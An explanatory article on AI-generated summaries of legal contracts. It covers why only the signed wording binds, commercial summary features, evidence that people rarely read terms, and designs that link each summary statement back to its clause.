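# Language-model summaries of legal contracts and their links to the binding text

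## What makes contract wording binding, and what a generated summary is

A generated summary is a language model's shorter, plainer account of a contract. Language models are the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People now see these summaries on signing screens, in PDF readers and in chat windows, sometimes before they have looked at the contract itself. Courts, however, enforce the binding text, which is the wording the parties agreed to. Some people think a summary is a reasonable substitute for reading that would not otherwise happen. Others think it should guide the reader to the original, clause by clause. A more radical proposal is to make the short version itself binding.

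Take an invented contract between a small business and a company that provides it with software:

> This Agreement runs for twelve months at $500 a month and ends on 31 December. It renews for a further twelve months unless the Provider receives written notice from the Customer at least 60 days before the end date. The Customer may not give notice while any Fees are outstanding.

Several pages away, in a list of definitions, the customer would find this:

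> "Fees" means all sums the Provider has charged under this Agreement, including sums the Customer disputes.

A model that summarises the contract in plain English gives one line on how to leave:

> You can cancel with 60 days' notice.

The line is clear and sounds right, and a customer who relied on it alone could end up paying for another year.

### Why the original words bind

Under the duty to read, people who sign a contract generally have to honour its terms even if they did not read them. Despite the name, nobody is penalised simply for not reading. Much the same rule applies to terms of service, the standard contracts that users accept to use an online service. Manor and Li (2019), in *Plain English Summarization of Contracts*, point out that these are binding agreements even though users rarely read them. Courts make exceptions, for instance where the other side lied about what the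 document contained.

Under the parol evidence rule, which applies in England, the United States and other common-law countries, a court will generally not let either party use earlier statements to contradict a final written agreement. The rule covers letters and emails as well as speech. If a salesperson had told the customer in the example that she could leave whenever she liked, the written renewal term would normally prevail. There are many exceptions, which vary from place to place. Courts may hear outside evidence to settle an ambiguity or to prove fraud or misrepresentation, and the rule does not cover statements made after signing.

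The rule has the most force when the document is the whole deal, so drafters usually add a clause stating that the signed document is the whole contract and that outside statements do not count. This is an entire-agreement clause, which American lawyers also call a merger or integration clause. Many courts treat the clause as a presumption that the other party can rebut. Even so, a summary shown on screen before signing looks very much like the outside statements the clause aims to exclude.

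A defined term is a word, usually capitalised, to which the contract gives its own meaning. In the example, "Fees" is a defined term that includes money most people would not think they owed. Real contracts rely heavily on defined terms. Docusign (2025), the electronic-signature company, defines "AI Output" in the terms for its AI features to include summaries. Under those terms, the "AI Services" that generate AI Output are part of the "Docusign Services", but AI Output itself is not. Other capitalised words in the same document take their meaning from a separate agreement. Nobody could work out these meanings from the sentences in which the words appear.

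### How a model turns a contract into a summary

A language model writes a summary one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The software first splits the contract and an instruction, such as "summarise this in plain English", into tokens. The model uses all of them to calculate how probable each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the summary is complete. Training makes the summary likely to be fluent and largely faithful to the contract. But this basic process does not compare the finished sentence with the clause, although developers can add checking steps and newer models often work through the source before they answer. The summary may still omit a condition or contain a hallucination, which is a statement that the source contradicts or does not support. Docusign warns its customers that output may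 be incorrect, citing the "probabilistic nature of machine learning".

Older summarising software was mostly extractive, meaning that it scored the sentences of a document and copied out the best ones unchanged. Abstractive software composes new sentences. An extractive summary can leave out something vital, but every word in it comes from the contract, whereas rewriting may change the meaning. For the example contract, an extractive program might copy the whole sentence about renewal. The summary "You can cancel with 60 days' notice" is abstractive, because the word "cancel" occurs in neither the clause nor the definition.

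In 2019 Manor and Li, linguists at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed summarising contracts in plain English as a research task. They noted that the companies already working on contract summaries kept their research behind a paywall and aimed it at lawyers. Manor and Li collected 446 contract sections, each paired with a volunteer's summary, from TL;DRLegal and TOS;DR, two websites whose members explain software licences, terms of service and privacy policies to the public. Members need no legal training, so Manor, who had spent three years drafting contracts for a software company, checked their work. She rejected 369 summaries from TOS;DR. Most repeated another summary of the same passage, but 63 only quoted the original, 24 contained opinions that the text did not support, and 20 gave only a topic.

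The remaining summaries were heavily reworded. Manor and Li report that 41.4% of the words in the summaries did not appear in the sections they summarised, nor did 92.3% of the four-word sequences. The average section had about 106 words and the average summary about 17. Standard readability formulas put the reading age of the summaries six years lower than that of the sections. Rejecting verbatim quotations must have raised both percentages somewhat, but the 63 rejected are too few to account for them.

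The pair then tried simple extractive programs, which copy sentences from the text, on the same sections. They scored the results with ROUGE, a measure of how many words a program's summary shares with a human one. The best program scored 24.4 on single words, and one that picked sentences at random scored 22.3. On a standard collection of news articles the gap was far wider, 43.6 against 35.8. Journalists put the main facts first, whereas the sentences within a section of a contract tend to resemble one another. In one clause, users of Google's game services agree to cover Google's losses and legal costs. A volunteer had summarized it as "Don't blame Google," but the extractive programs could only return the whole clause, a single sentence of 136 words. ROUGE rewards shared vocabulary and does not measure legal accuracy, so the test does not show which summary would serve a reader better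 in a dispute. It does show that copying sentences will not produce the kind of summary people write for one another.

In 2019 there were too few pairs of contracts and matching plain-English summaries to train a program to rewrite contracts. Large general-purpose models can put legal language into plain English without being trained on such pairs, and commercial products followed.

### Who supplies the summary

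A generated summary can come from the party that drafted the contract, the platform on which people sign it, or a chatbot the reader chose. The source matters even if the wording is identical, because a court will want to know whose statement it was and the suppliers do not all have the same interests.

**The drafting party.** A company that writes a contract can also generate a summary and place it above the "I agree" button. The company chooses which points to mention, and it gains when the customer signs. But the summary is plainly the company's own statement, and a false account of its own contract may amount to misrepresentation, which is one of the exceptions to the parol evidence rule. Ordinary office software can now produce these summaries. Anthropic released Claude for Word in a test version in April 2026. Artificial Lawyer's *Anthropic Targets Lawyers With Claude For Word* (2026)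 reports that the first example use on the product's page is legal contract review, with a ready-made prompt to summarise the key commercial terms. In a guide for legal teams, Anthropic also suggests having Claude review a collection of contracts and produce a summary for due diligence. Lawyers can use the same tools on a contract that the other side drafted.

The signing platform Docusign first let signers search for a term and see the relevant passages highlighted in the original text, with no words added. *Bringing Generative AI to Contracts and Agreements* then introduced Agreement Summarization, a feature that ran on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service and was available to a limited group of customers. In June 2025, a user asked Docusign's forum how to stop the summary "popping up" at every signing (bdwilliams, 2025, *How To Disable AI Summary?*). A moderator replied that the setting was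 on the sender's side, and that signers who did not want a summary did not have to click the button.

Docusign (2026) announced the current version on 13 January 2026. The signer sees a plain-English summary of the key terms and can type in questions, such as "What happens if I need to cancel?" The answers come from Iris, an engine that Docusign says draws on contract-specific data and is more accurate than general-purpose models. According to Fast Company's *Docusign's AI will now help you understand what you're signing*, the answers link to the relevant sections of the document. The launch covered the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In a blog post, Docusign says the feature covers all English-language documents sent for signature worldwide.

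Docusign's customers are largely the businesses that send contracts out, and it markets the summaries to them as a way of getting signatures. Its January release page lists the signer features under the heading "Drive Conversion" (Docusign, 2026). Elsewhere, Docusign promises senders "faster completion and a higher conversion rate". In August 2026, *Trainer Tip*, by a Docusign employee (Rodrigues, 2026), recommended the feature for leases, HR forms and non-disclosure agreements, to build trust and improve completion rates. None of this proves that the summaries are slanted, and a signer who understands a fair deal may well sign it sooner. But the sender's side controls whether a signer gets a summary, and it would lose a conversion if the summary helped her decide not to sign.

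The launch material also cites a survey of 1,000 Americans in which nearly 75% said they would feel more confident with an AI summary, though feeling more confident is not the same as understanding the contract. Windows Central observed that Docusign does not advertise the feature as a way to avoid reading, but that it is hard to imagine people using it any other way. That use is substitution, in which the reader acts on the summary instead of the binding text. Docusign is more cautious in its contract terms than in its marketing. It gives no warranty for the output, leaves the customer responsible for reviewing it, and states that it is not legal advice.

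Adobe has a similar feature in Acrobat Sign, its signing service, for certain business accounts. The sender chooses whether recipients see a summary, and Adobe instructs users to treat the complete agreement as "the authoritative source". Adobe's help pages conflict on how involved the sender is in the summary's wording. According to the user guide, the software generates the summary automatically after the agreement is sent, so the sender cannot review it first. The administrator guide describes a sender who generates the summary, reviews it and then decides whether to share it. It also recommends that senders "review and edit" summaries before sending the agreement, although according to both guides no summary exists at that point. The conflict could matter in a dispute, because a sender who has read and approved a summary looks much more like its author than one who ticked a box before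 the software had written it.

Smaller platforms have followed the same path. DottedSign, for example, offers signers a one-click summary of a pending contract in the language they prefer.

The reader can also upload the contract to a chatbot of their choice. OpenAI's *Working with files in ChatGPT* (2026) lists summarising PDFs as a use for uploaded files, and OpenAI suggests the prompt "Check this contract for overly complex language" on its training site. According to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, a text document can be up to 2 million tokens long, far longer than any ordinary contract, and free users can upload three files a day. The drafting party plays no part in producing the summary and will probably never see it. The drafter's incentives therefore do not shape the summary, but the drafter has also made no statement that the reader could hold it to. FindLaw interprets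 OpenAI's usage rules to mean that ChatGPT can still help with legal questions, but that an expert should check the results.

People don't always choose to use these summaries, since Adobe, Google and Microsoft have built them into the software people use to open documents. In February 2025 Adobe gave the AI Assistant in Acrobat, its PDF reader, the ability to recognise a contract, including a scanned one, and produce an overview with its key terms. The assistant can compare up to ten contracts, and it cost $4.99 a month at launch. Its statements have clause links, which are clickable citations that take the reader to the source passage. Adobe still advertises these links for contracts in *Generative AI for Documents*.

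Since June 2025, Google's Gemini model has automatically summarised PDFs that people with eligible plans open in Google Drive. The summary appears on a card alongside the PDF (Google, 2025). Readers can turn the cards off, according to Google's *Get updates & summaries on your files with Gemini in Drive*.

When a Word document opens, Microsoft's Copilot assistant may place a summary above the text. Readers who ask Copilot for a summary can call up citations to the document, but Microsoft's *Create a summary of your document with Copilot in Word* says that Copilot does not always cite the later parts, where drafters often put termination and notice terms. In OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage, users may not see the original at all. Microsoft's *Summarize your files with Copilot* presents being able to summarise a file without opening it as a convenience.

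TechRadar's *Docusign wants to use AI* reports that Docusign's AI is also available inside ChatGPT, so a signer who asks her own chatbot for a second opinion may get it from the company that the sender hired.

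## The case for letting people rely on summaries

A customer who sees "You can cancel with 60 days' notice" before signing the invented contract learns that she has to give notice, and roughly how much, even though the summary is a poor account of the renewal clause. If she had signed without reading anything, she would have known neither, and the duty to read would still have bound her to the clause. People who defend substitution say the fair comparison is with no reading at all, so a generated summary only has to do more good than harm, even though it will often look bad next to a lawyer's careful reading.

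The argument depends on how many people would otherwise have read the contract. For online terms, the answer is very few.

### How many people read the terms

The best evidence comes from records of what people did. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) uses browsing records from January 2007, when a research company logged every web page that a representative panel of American households opened, and for how long. The study covers visits by 45,091 of these households to the websites of 66 companies that sold software or gave it away. All 66 posted the licence agreement, the contract that governs use of the software, where shoppers could open it before buying.

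Shoppers made 120,545 visits of at least two pages to the companies that charged for software, and they opened a licence in 55 of them. Many visitors might only have come for a manual or an advert, so the researchers also looked at people who had started to pay. Over the month, 6 of these 3,534 people, or 0.17%, had opened a licence. Few of the people who opened one can have read it through. In the 55 visits, the median time on the licence was 29 seconds, while the average licence was 2,277 words long, which takes eight to ten minutes to read.

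The version of the study that Bakos and colleagues published in 2014 covered 48,154 monthly visitors and 90 companies. As before, one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence.

The 2009 version left out companies that made buyers click "I agree" beside the licence before paying, so it measured who goes looking for the terms. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* covers people who were shown the licence while installing a program. About 2,500 users spent a median of six seconds on that screen. One software company put a promise in its licence to pay anyone who wrote to an email address given in the text. According to PC Pitstop's *Blindly Accepting Terms & Conditions*, the first person to write in did so after four months and more than 3,000 downloads, and received $1,000.

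*The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2016) tested whether people would object to absurd terms of service. In the study, 543 people signed up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Nearly three-quarters skipped its privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would take an adult of average reading speed 15 to 17 minutes to read. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% agreed. The terms let NameDrop share users' data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and required a first-born child as payment. The paper reports that 98% missed these clauses. No court would enforce the clause about the child, but a person who overlooks it will probably overlook a renewal term too.

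Reading everything is hardly realistic. Chen, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, cite an estimate by McDonald and Cranor that Americans would need 201 hours a year to read all the online policies they come across. Bakos and colleagues concluded from their own data that people seem to be put off by the effort of reading and understanding a licence, since opening one takes only a click. Laws that make companies display their terms more prominently don't reduce that effort, but a short plain-English summary might.

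### Why Docusign's survey found the opposite

Docusign reports a very different figure. In the launch survey of 1,000 Americans, run on the polling service OnePulse in December 2025, it found that only 2% skip or skim agreements. Docusign calls it a myth that people just scroll to the bottom. If that figure held for contracts in general, the argument from non-reading would fail, because summaries would mostly be an alternative to reading that people already do.

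Part of the gap comes from asking people what they do instead of watching them. Bakos and colleagues reviewed three earlier surveys of students. In the first, 4% of students who shopped online said they generally read standard contracts. In the second, 60% said they skimmed a contract or read parts of it before agreeing. In the third, about 80% said they did not read contracts at all. They guessed that such surveys greatly overstate reading, because the questions put respondents on the spot. The answers also depend on the wording. Someone who checks only the rent and the end date of a lease can honestly say that she doesn't skip reading it. Docusign's announcements do not give the wording of the question it asked.

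The people and the documents also differ. Docusign describes its respondents as Americans who regularly review or sign contracts. They may have been thinking of leases and job offers, whereas the browsing study covered software with a median price of $64, and people probably don't read both with the same care. Even so, according to an older DocuSign sales datasheet, *Send, Sign and Succeed with the World's #1 Electronic Signature Solution*, signers complete 50% of agreements in less than 15 minutes. That leaves little time to read anything long, although many of those agreements were no doubt short forms.

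Nearly 60% of the survey's respondents also admitted agreeing to terms they did not fully understand. If both figures are right, most respondents have at some point read a contract, failed to follow part of it and signed anyway. A summary could help these people too, but the argument depends on people who do not read the contract. Comparing a summary with not reading is well justified for terms of service and software licences. With a lease, or a contract between two businesses, a summary may well replace some reading that would have happened.

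### Software that reads for the customer

Legal scholars have argued that a customer who reads nothing can still benefit from other people's reading. If enough buyers know the terms and refuse bad ones, a seller that cannot tell these buyers from the rest has to offer everyone decent terms. This is the informed-minority hypothesis, and American scholars and judges have often relied on it as a reason not to interfere with standard contracts.

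The size of the minority needed depends on how much fair terms cost the seller. Suppose a program sells for a price *p*, and fair terms cost the seller *c* more per copy than harsh ones. A fraction *a* of buyers know the terms and walk away if they are harsh, while the others buy regardless. Ignoring other costs, the seller earns *p* − *c* per potential buyer with fair terms and (1 − *a*)*p* with harsh ones, so fair terms pay only if *a* is at least *c*/*p*. Bakos and colleagues took maintenance and support as a typical example of a term that buyers value, and put its cost at about 20% of the price. At least 20% of buyers would then have to know the terms, which is 200 times the share they found.

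*Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (Arbel and Becher, 2022) examines "smart readers", language models that read, analyse and assess contracts and privacy policies. Such a tool could put a clause into simpler words, adapt the explanation to the user and answer questions. It could also compare the contract with others on the market. From a summary of one contract, a customer can learn that she must give 60 days' notice, but not whether a rival would have asked for 30. Arbel and Becher accept that many people won't use smart readers, but they think modest uptake could be enough to make firms compete over their terms.

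For that to happen, customers who learn of a bad term have to be willing to refuse it. In the NameDrop experiment, people who declined the terms of service had spent 90 seconds longer on them. This is a hint of such willingness, but those people may just have been more cautious. Sellers must also be unable to tell which customers have a smart reader. Arbel and Becher warn that firms might offer worse terms to customers without one, and people who read nothing would then lose the protection they used to get from those who did.

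Arbel and Becher also note that a lawyer who misreads a lease harms one client, but a widely used model could make the same mistake for all its users at once. A model might also present an unenforceable term as binding, and the customer might then obey it. Arbel and Becher want people to weigh such errors against the errors that humans make. They also worry that judges and policymakers will relax consumer protections too soon. The law protects consumers from harsh terms partly because they cannot be expected to read them, and a court might find that reason less persuasive once everyone has a tool that can read contracts for them.

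Arbel and Becher later tested how well models simplify contracts. *How Smart Are Smart Readers?* reports in its abstract that the models cut the length of contracts by 66.9% and the reading time by 14 minutes and 41 seconds. They also brought college-level text down to a level that a fifth-grader, aged about ten, could read. An abstract on the blog of Public Citizen, a consumer group, in *Arbel & Becher paper on the pluses and minuses*, gives the cut in length as 49%, so the figure changed between versions. The study was published as a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook in February 2025, and today's models are considerably stronger than any available then.

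Arbel and Becher judged that the models did this without "considerably compromising" the essential information. That is encouraging for someone who would otherwise have read nothing, but less so for the customer in the example, whose summary left out only one condition, the one about unpaid fees. Length and reading level also don't measure whether a consumer understood the contract correctly.

### From summaries to agents

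In 2026 several writers extended the argument from tools that explain a contract to AI agents that act for the customer. Page (2026), in *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?*, expects AI to reduce firms' ability to profit from customers' limited time and attention. One of his examples is a journalist who subscribed to the *New York Times* online in 2017 and found that he could cancel only by telephone. He never finished cancelling, and the payments stopped when his credit card was stolen and he had to cancel the card.

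An agent could help the customer in the invented contract avoid a similar outcome. It could find the definition of "Fees", tell her to settle the disputed invoice, and send the notice by 1 November, 60 days before the contract ends. This is about as far as substitution can go, because she would have read neither the contract nor a summary of it.

The financial writer Marc Rubinstein has asked whether agents with unlimited attention could be the downfall of financial firms, which thrive on inattentive customers. Birch (2026), in *There's No Such Thing As "Small Print" Anymore*, answers yes and gives the example of car insurance, where nobody wants to read and compare the policies but a bot will. Neely (2026), in *Customer inattention pays for much of the economy*, passes on a gloomier forecast from a newsletter called 99d. Credit-card rewards, for example, depend on cardholders who never make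 the most of them. If everyone has an agent, nobody will be left to pay for the good deals. Firms may then withdraw them, deliberately put obstacles back and send out agents of their own. Neely points out that most of this is reasoning, not data, which is also true of the hopeful forecasts.

Firms could also respond by writing contracts with the summarising model in mind. Arbel and Becher warn of subtle changes to the text that mislead a model. Putting a definition several pages from the clause it affects, as in the invented contract, might be enough. A drafter could run different versions of a clause through the popular chatbots and keep the one with the most reassuring summary. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* describes a similar change in payment fraud, where criminals can now fool the AI that the victim asks for help instead of fooling the victim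 directly.

This is a serious problem for the argument from non-reading, because a customer who reads only the summary cannot notice it. But the drafter takes a risk. The wording stays in the contract, where a rival, a regulator or a different model can find it, and records of the drafter's experiments would be very damaging in court.

### Docusign's case, and who pays for the summary

On the Decoder podcast on 2 February 2026, Docusign's chief executive, Allan Thygesen, defended giving summaries to signers (transcript in The Verge, *Docusign’s CEO on the dangers of trusting AI*). He said Docusign had long offered summaries to the companies that send contracts, but waited to give them to consumers until it thought they were accurate enough. When the host, Nilay Patel, mentioned a colleague who already pasted her agreements into ChatGPT, Thygesen replied, "Exactly." He thought offering no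 AI service was not really an option. He was comfortable with the disclaimers and said the bigger question was a moral one. He argued that Docusign was in the best position to explain the contract to the signer, and that it would be a "dereliction of duty" not to.

Thygesen added that people should take anything really sensitive to a lawyer, then laughed and admitted, "They just sign." He was talking about legal advice, not reading, so the remark does not flatly contradict his company's survey. But the same reasoning applies as in the argument that people don't read contracts anyway. Most signers were never going to pay a lawyer, and a summary is better than no help.

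It is less clear that Docusign is the right company to give that help. Senders pay for the service, and Thygesen said of signers, "they don't pay us anything." In the launch announcement, product executive Mangesh Bhandarkar said the summaries "eliminate signer hesitation".

Signers sometimes ought to hesitate. A customer who stops at the sentence about outstanding fees has understood the invented contract better than one who signs straight away, but a summary without that sentence would probably get more signatures. A product team that tested several styles of summary and kept the one with the highest completion rate could end up with the most soothing one, without anyone at the platform intending it.

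Docusign has a reason to treat signers well. Thygesen told The Verge that senders choose Docusign partly because recipients trust it, and a reputation for misleading summaries would damage that trust. But this is a weak safeguard, since signers will seldom discover that a summary was wrong unless they get into a dispute. If readers choose their own chatbot instead, its maker has interests too. Neely (2026), in *AI agents could shift market power towards consumers*, asks who pays for a customer's agent and what happens when the customer's interests conflict with those of the platform that runs it.

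Docusign's evidence that summaries help is mostly about how people feel. Thygesen said the company's own testing found that people felt more comfortable and confident, and still knew that sensitive matters need a lawyer. But a fluent summary could make signers more confident even if it was wrong. Measuring understanding requires questioning people about the contract after they read the summary. Chen and colleagues, who built a browser extension that answers questions about terms of service, acknowledge that they have not yet studied whether it improves users' understanding.

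A customer who has read nothing usually knows it, so when she wants to end the contract, she may look up the renewal clause and find the condition about fees. A customer who remembers "60 days' notice" from a summary has less reason to look. She sends her notice in October with a disputed invoice still unpaid, so the contract renews for another year.

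## The case for tying every summary to the original clause

If the customer could click on "You can cancel with 60 days' notice" and go straight to the renewal clause, she would find the sentence about outstanding fees directly below the one about notice, and might reconsider. People who want clause links in every summary accept that few customers will read a whole contract. They object to a summary that replaces the contract, because a court will enforce wording the customer has never seen.

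Huang, August and Sundaram (2026) argue in *TermSight* that even a good paraphrase of a contract has no legal force, because the contract's own words create the rights and duties. They contrast this with news articles and research papers, since a good paraphrase of a news article reports the same events as the original. They conclude that generated text should help people read the original contract and never replace it. Their rule for designers is that a reader must be able to get from any summary to the original wording in at most one click.

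In a study run before anything was built, 20 people each spent 15 minutes with the terms of service of a large website such as Reddit, Amazon or Netflix. Three of them opened a policy with a summary at the top, and all three later noticed that the summary left out key details. One complained that it did not mention the company's power to close an account for no reason. Twelve people found the section headings vague. One skipped a section headed "Content" and later discovered that it dealt with intellectual property rights over what users post. Under Reddit's terms, headings are "for reference only" and play no part in interpretation.

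The companies supplied those summaries themselves, so the complaints are little evidence of how well language models summarise. But the complaints do suggest that a short, friendly text can distract people from the terms that matter most to them.

The claim that only the literal words bind is slightly too strong, since a court may hold a company responsible for a false account of its own contract. A reader who reaches the binding text may also still not understand it. When Huang and colleagues tested their own system, people found terms of service easier to read but did not answer more questions about them correctly.

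### How to build the links

A side-by-side view shows the summary next to the contract, usually with links between them. Most of the work happens before the reader sees anything.

The software begins by dividing the contract into numbered passages. If a passage is a page long, the reader has to hunt through it for the relevant words. If the software cuts a sentence in half, it may separate a duty from its condition. A model then writes one statement for each passage. The invented contract divides neatly into four:

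| Passage | Contract wording | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | This Agreement runs for twelve months at $500 a month and ends on 31 December. | You pay $500 a month for a year, until 31 December. |
| 2 | It renews for a further twelve months unless the Provider receives written notice from the Customer at least 60 days before the end date. | It renews for another year unless the provider gets your written notice at least 60 days before it ends. |
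| 3 | The Customer may not give notice while any Fees are outstanding. | You can't give notice while you owe fees. |
| 4 | "Fees" means all sums the Provider has charged under this Agreement, including sums the Customer disputes. | Fees include charges you dispute. |

This is already better than the one-line summary, because the model has to write something about the fees sentence. The software also stores the exact position of each passage, so it can highlight the right words even if the same phrase appears elsewhere in the contract. Passage 2, for example, runs from character 80 to character 216 of the renewal clause.

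Models sometimes misquote. *ContraVis* (2026), a research tool that looks for contradictions within a contract, therefore instructs its model to give evidence only as verbatim quotations from the contract. A model can fail to follow this instruction, so a careful developer also has an ordinary program search the contract for each quotation and reject any it cannot find. The search has to allow for line breaks and different styles of quotation mark, or it will reject accurate quotations.

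A successful search proves that the quoted words are in the contract, but not that they support the statement. How hard that is to check depends on the statement. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) sorts claims about contracts into numbers, dates, obligations or entitlements, and other facts such as which country's law applies. A program can check a number or a date by comparing it directly with the source. "You can cancel with 60 days' notice" would pass that check because 60 is the right number, even though "You can cancel", a claim about an entitlement, is wrong.

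To check an entitlement, the developer can give a model the statement and the passage and ask whether the passage supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) points out that exceptions and negation make this difficult even after the evidence has been found. In the example, a careful model given only passage 2 should reject "You can cancel with 60 days' notice", because the passage lets the customer stop the contract from renewing but does not let her leave in March.

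The statement about passage 3 would pass, but it could still mislead a customer who is disputing an invoice and so does not think she owes the money. The software therefore has to look up defined terms and follow cross-references such as "subject to clause 14". *Lexplorer* (2026), which presents an interface for reading European Union law, describes how the meaning of one legal passage depends on others that may be in different documents. Once the software has attached passage 4, the model can rewrite the statement as "You can't give notice while any charge is unpaid, even one you dispute", with links to both passages. The software then has to test the new statement against both together.

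The links also have to lead to the version that the parties signed. If the parties change 60 days to 90 during negotiations, the customer's deadline moves from 1 November to 2 October. A summary of the earlier draft would then give the wrong date, even though its links still worked. One safeguard is to store a digital fingerprint of the signed file, a code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and to withhold the summary if it was made from a file with a different fingerprint.

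*Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (2026) describes a useful model for handling later amendments, in which software translates contracts into rules a computer can run. Each clause has a start date and an end date, and after an amendment the software retranslates only the affected clauses. For a summary, the affected clauses would include every clause that uses an amended definition. If the parties redefined "Fees", the statement about passage 3 would need rewriting even though the wording of passage 3 had not changed.

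Finally, the screen should mark any passage that no statement covers, because a reader could click on every link in a summary and still not learn what it left out. If the provider showed only "You can cancel with 60 days' notice", linked to passage 2, the other three passages would be marked, including the one about fees. In a long contract with a short summary, though, nearly every passage would be marked, and the reader would have little idea where to look.

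### TermSight and Traceable Text

Huang and colleagues presented TermSight, a reading tool for terms of service, at the human-computer interaction conference CHI in April 2026. The tool splits each policy at its headings and then into chunks of about 250 words. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, divides each chunk into single-topic passages and summarizes each passage in one sentence of at most 12 words. The passages do not overlap and together make up the whole document, so every part of the contract has a summary.

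The researchers chose the 12-word limit by trial and error. With a lower limit, the model broke the text into too many fragments, and with a higher one it packed too much into each summary for people to skim. In the example, passage 2 might become "Renews another year without written notice 60 days before the end date." This uses all 12 words, leaving no room for the rule that the provider must have received the notice by then.

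The summaries appear in a column to the left of the contract. Clicking a summary takes the reader to the passage it summarizes, and clicking a coloured bar beside the passage takes her back. An early version could also place each summary next to its passage. Seven of the eight people who tried it preferred the separate column because it required less scrolling.

A passage is coloured red if it gives control to the company, green if it gives control to the user, and yellow if it is neutral. The colour is stronger if the passage matters to this reader, which GPT-4o judges from a short description of what she uses the service for and what she worries about. The sentence barring notice while fees are outstanding would presumably be bright red. A bar beside each policy's name shows the mix of colours in that policy.

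TermSight also underlines difficult phrases. When the reader clicks on one, the software searches the stored policies for the 15 most relevant chunks and writes a definition from them, along with an imaginary scenario. This could show the customer what "Fees" means even when the explanation is several pages away, if she thought to click on such an ordinary word.

Summarising every passage produces a lot of text. TermSight divided the policies of one social media service into 759 passages, so at 12 words each the summaries could run to about 9,000 words. It classified 172 of the passages as relevant to the reader described in the study. Summaries of those could come to about 2,000 words, nearly as long as the average software licence, which Bakos and colleagues found almost nobody opened.

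Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, start from the summary instead. They designed their system for patients reading doctors' notes, but it would work in much the same way for contracts. It prompts GPT-4 three times, first to summarise the source in plain language, then to split the summary into the smallest claims it can, and finally to match each claim to a passage in the source.

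Hovering over a claim in the summary highlights the matching passage in the original beside it, and hovering over a technical phrase in the original shows the plain version. Holding down the Option key highlights every source passage that has a match, so the reader can see what the summary left out. A claim with no match stays unhighlighted, which may mean that GPT-4 made it up.

This design keeps the summary short, but GPT-4 omits material before it makes any links. It also reconstructs the links after writing the summary, and Kambhamettu and colleagues caution that they may not reflect how the model arrived at it. If the customer's one-line summary were processed this way, GPT-4 would probably link it to passage 2, and she would have to notice for herself that passage 3 had no link.

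Both teams checked their systems' output. For Traceable Text, doctors specialising in clinical informatics reviewed 159 links from ten medical notes. Of these, 129 (81%) were completely correct. Another 18 had a slight mismatch in meaning, as when a claim about a "sore throat and cough" linked to a diagnosis that often, but not always, causes both. The remaining 12 were wrong, mostly because the summary contained a hallucination, though some linked to only part of the relevant text. On average, each note had three flawed links.

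Huang and colleagues checked a random sample of 116 passages from TermSight and found five with imperfect labels, three about whom the passage favoured and two about its relevance. They found no case where a passage favouring the company was labelled as neutral or as favouring the user, which would be the more dangerous mistake. They also read 113 definitions and 113 scenarios, and found one false scenario and four definitions that were too general because the terms of service never defined the phrase. They give no error rate for the 12-word summaries, which are the part of TermSight most like an ordinary generated summary.

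Both systems ran on models that are now well out of date, so their error rates don't describe current models, but some of the causes remain. All five of TermSight's faulty labels arose because GPT-4o received passages without the context it needed, and a stronger model would have the same trouble if given the same isolated passages.

### What a link cannot show

A link shows the reader where to look but does not guarantee that the text there supports the statement. *The Interface Is Downstream* (2026), a paper on working with AI agents, reports a small pilot in which a reviewer compared 28 citations with the passages they cited. Eight passages fully supported the claim, eight supported part of it and 12 did not support it at all. All 28 citations would have looked like evidence to a reader who did not open them, though the pilot did not involve contracts and was too small to generalise from.

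Many of the citations in the pilot also credited the wrong text. In 20 of 33, all or part of the claim came from an intermediate document, but the citation named that document's source. The same could happen if a company's software summarised a contract from its sales team's notes and then linked the summary to the contract's clauses.

A statement may also draw on several passages. In *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), who built similar links for people reading court judgments, warn that readers may have to work out which parts of an explanation the document states outright and which the model has pieced together. Linking a statement to only one clause hides that difference.

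Even a link to the right words cannot prove that there is no exception elsewhere. TermSight gives an example from a shopping site, where a sentence made certain purchases "final and binding". GPT-4o labelled the sentence as favouring the company, on the assumption that buyers could not get refunds. But the site's separate return policy allowed refunds in some cases, such as when an item did not match its description. A reader who followed a link to the sentence would have found the words "final and binding" and taken them as confirmation of the label.

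Linking is hardest when the answer depends on something missing from the contract. If the customer asks whether she can leave in March, the correct answer is that nothing in her contract allows it. No single passage proves this, so the software would have to link to the whole contract.

A bad link can be worse than none. Kambhamettu and colleagues worry that readers who see a claim linked to an unrelated passage may trust the claim more than they should. They had doctors correct the summaries and links in advance, which took 10 to 25 minutes for a 150-word summary of a 300-word note. If the time grew in proportion to length, correcting a summary of an average software licence would take between one and three hours. That might be worthwhile for a company's standard contract that millions of people accept, but hardly for a lease between two individuals.

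### Which products link to the contract

Adobe's Acrobat assistant, Microsoft's Copilot and Docusign's signing service all link to clauses in some way. Docusign attaches the links to its answers, which helps signers who know what to ask.

Open Government Products' *Pair-a-Legal* (2026) describes a newer tool that a technology team in the Singapore government was testing in January 2026. People can upload a lease, job offer, insurance policy or software subscription, and the tool picks out risky clauses and explains them in plain English. They can also highlight part of the document and ask about it. When asked the team's example question, "Can I cancel early?", the tool answers and shows where in the contract it found the answer.

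The tool also compares contracts with industry norms. In one example, it shows a user that the deductible on an insurance policy, the part of a claim that the customer pays, is 15% higher than average. This comparison could be more useful than anything in the policy, but the average is not in the policy, so the tool would also need to link to market data.

None of these descriptions mentions marking the clauses that a summary leaves out. Software that already links summaries to the contract could add this with fairly little work, since it has a record of the passages it cited. Senders who want quick signatures might be less keen to highlight the omitted clauses.

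### Showing the contract without new wording

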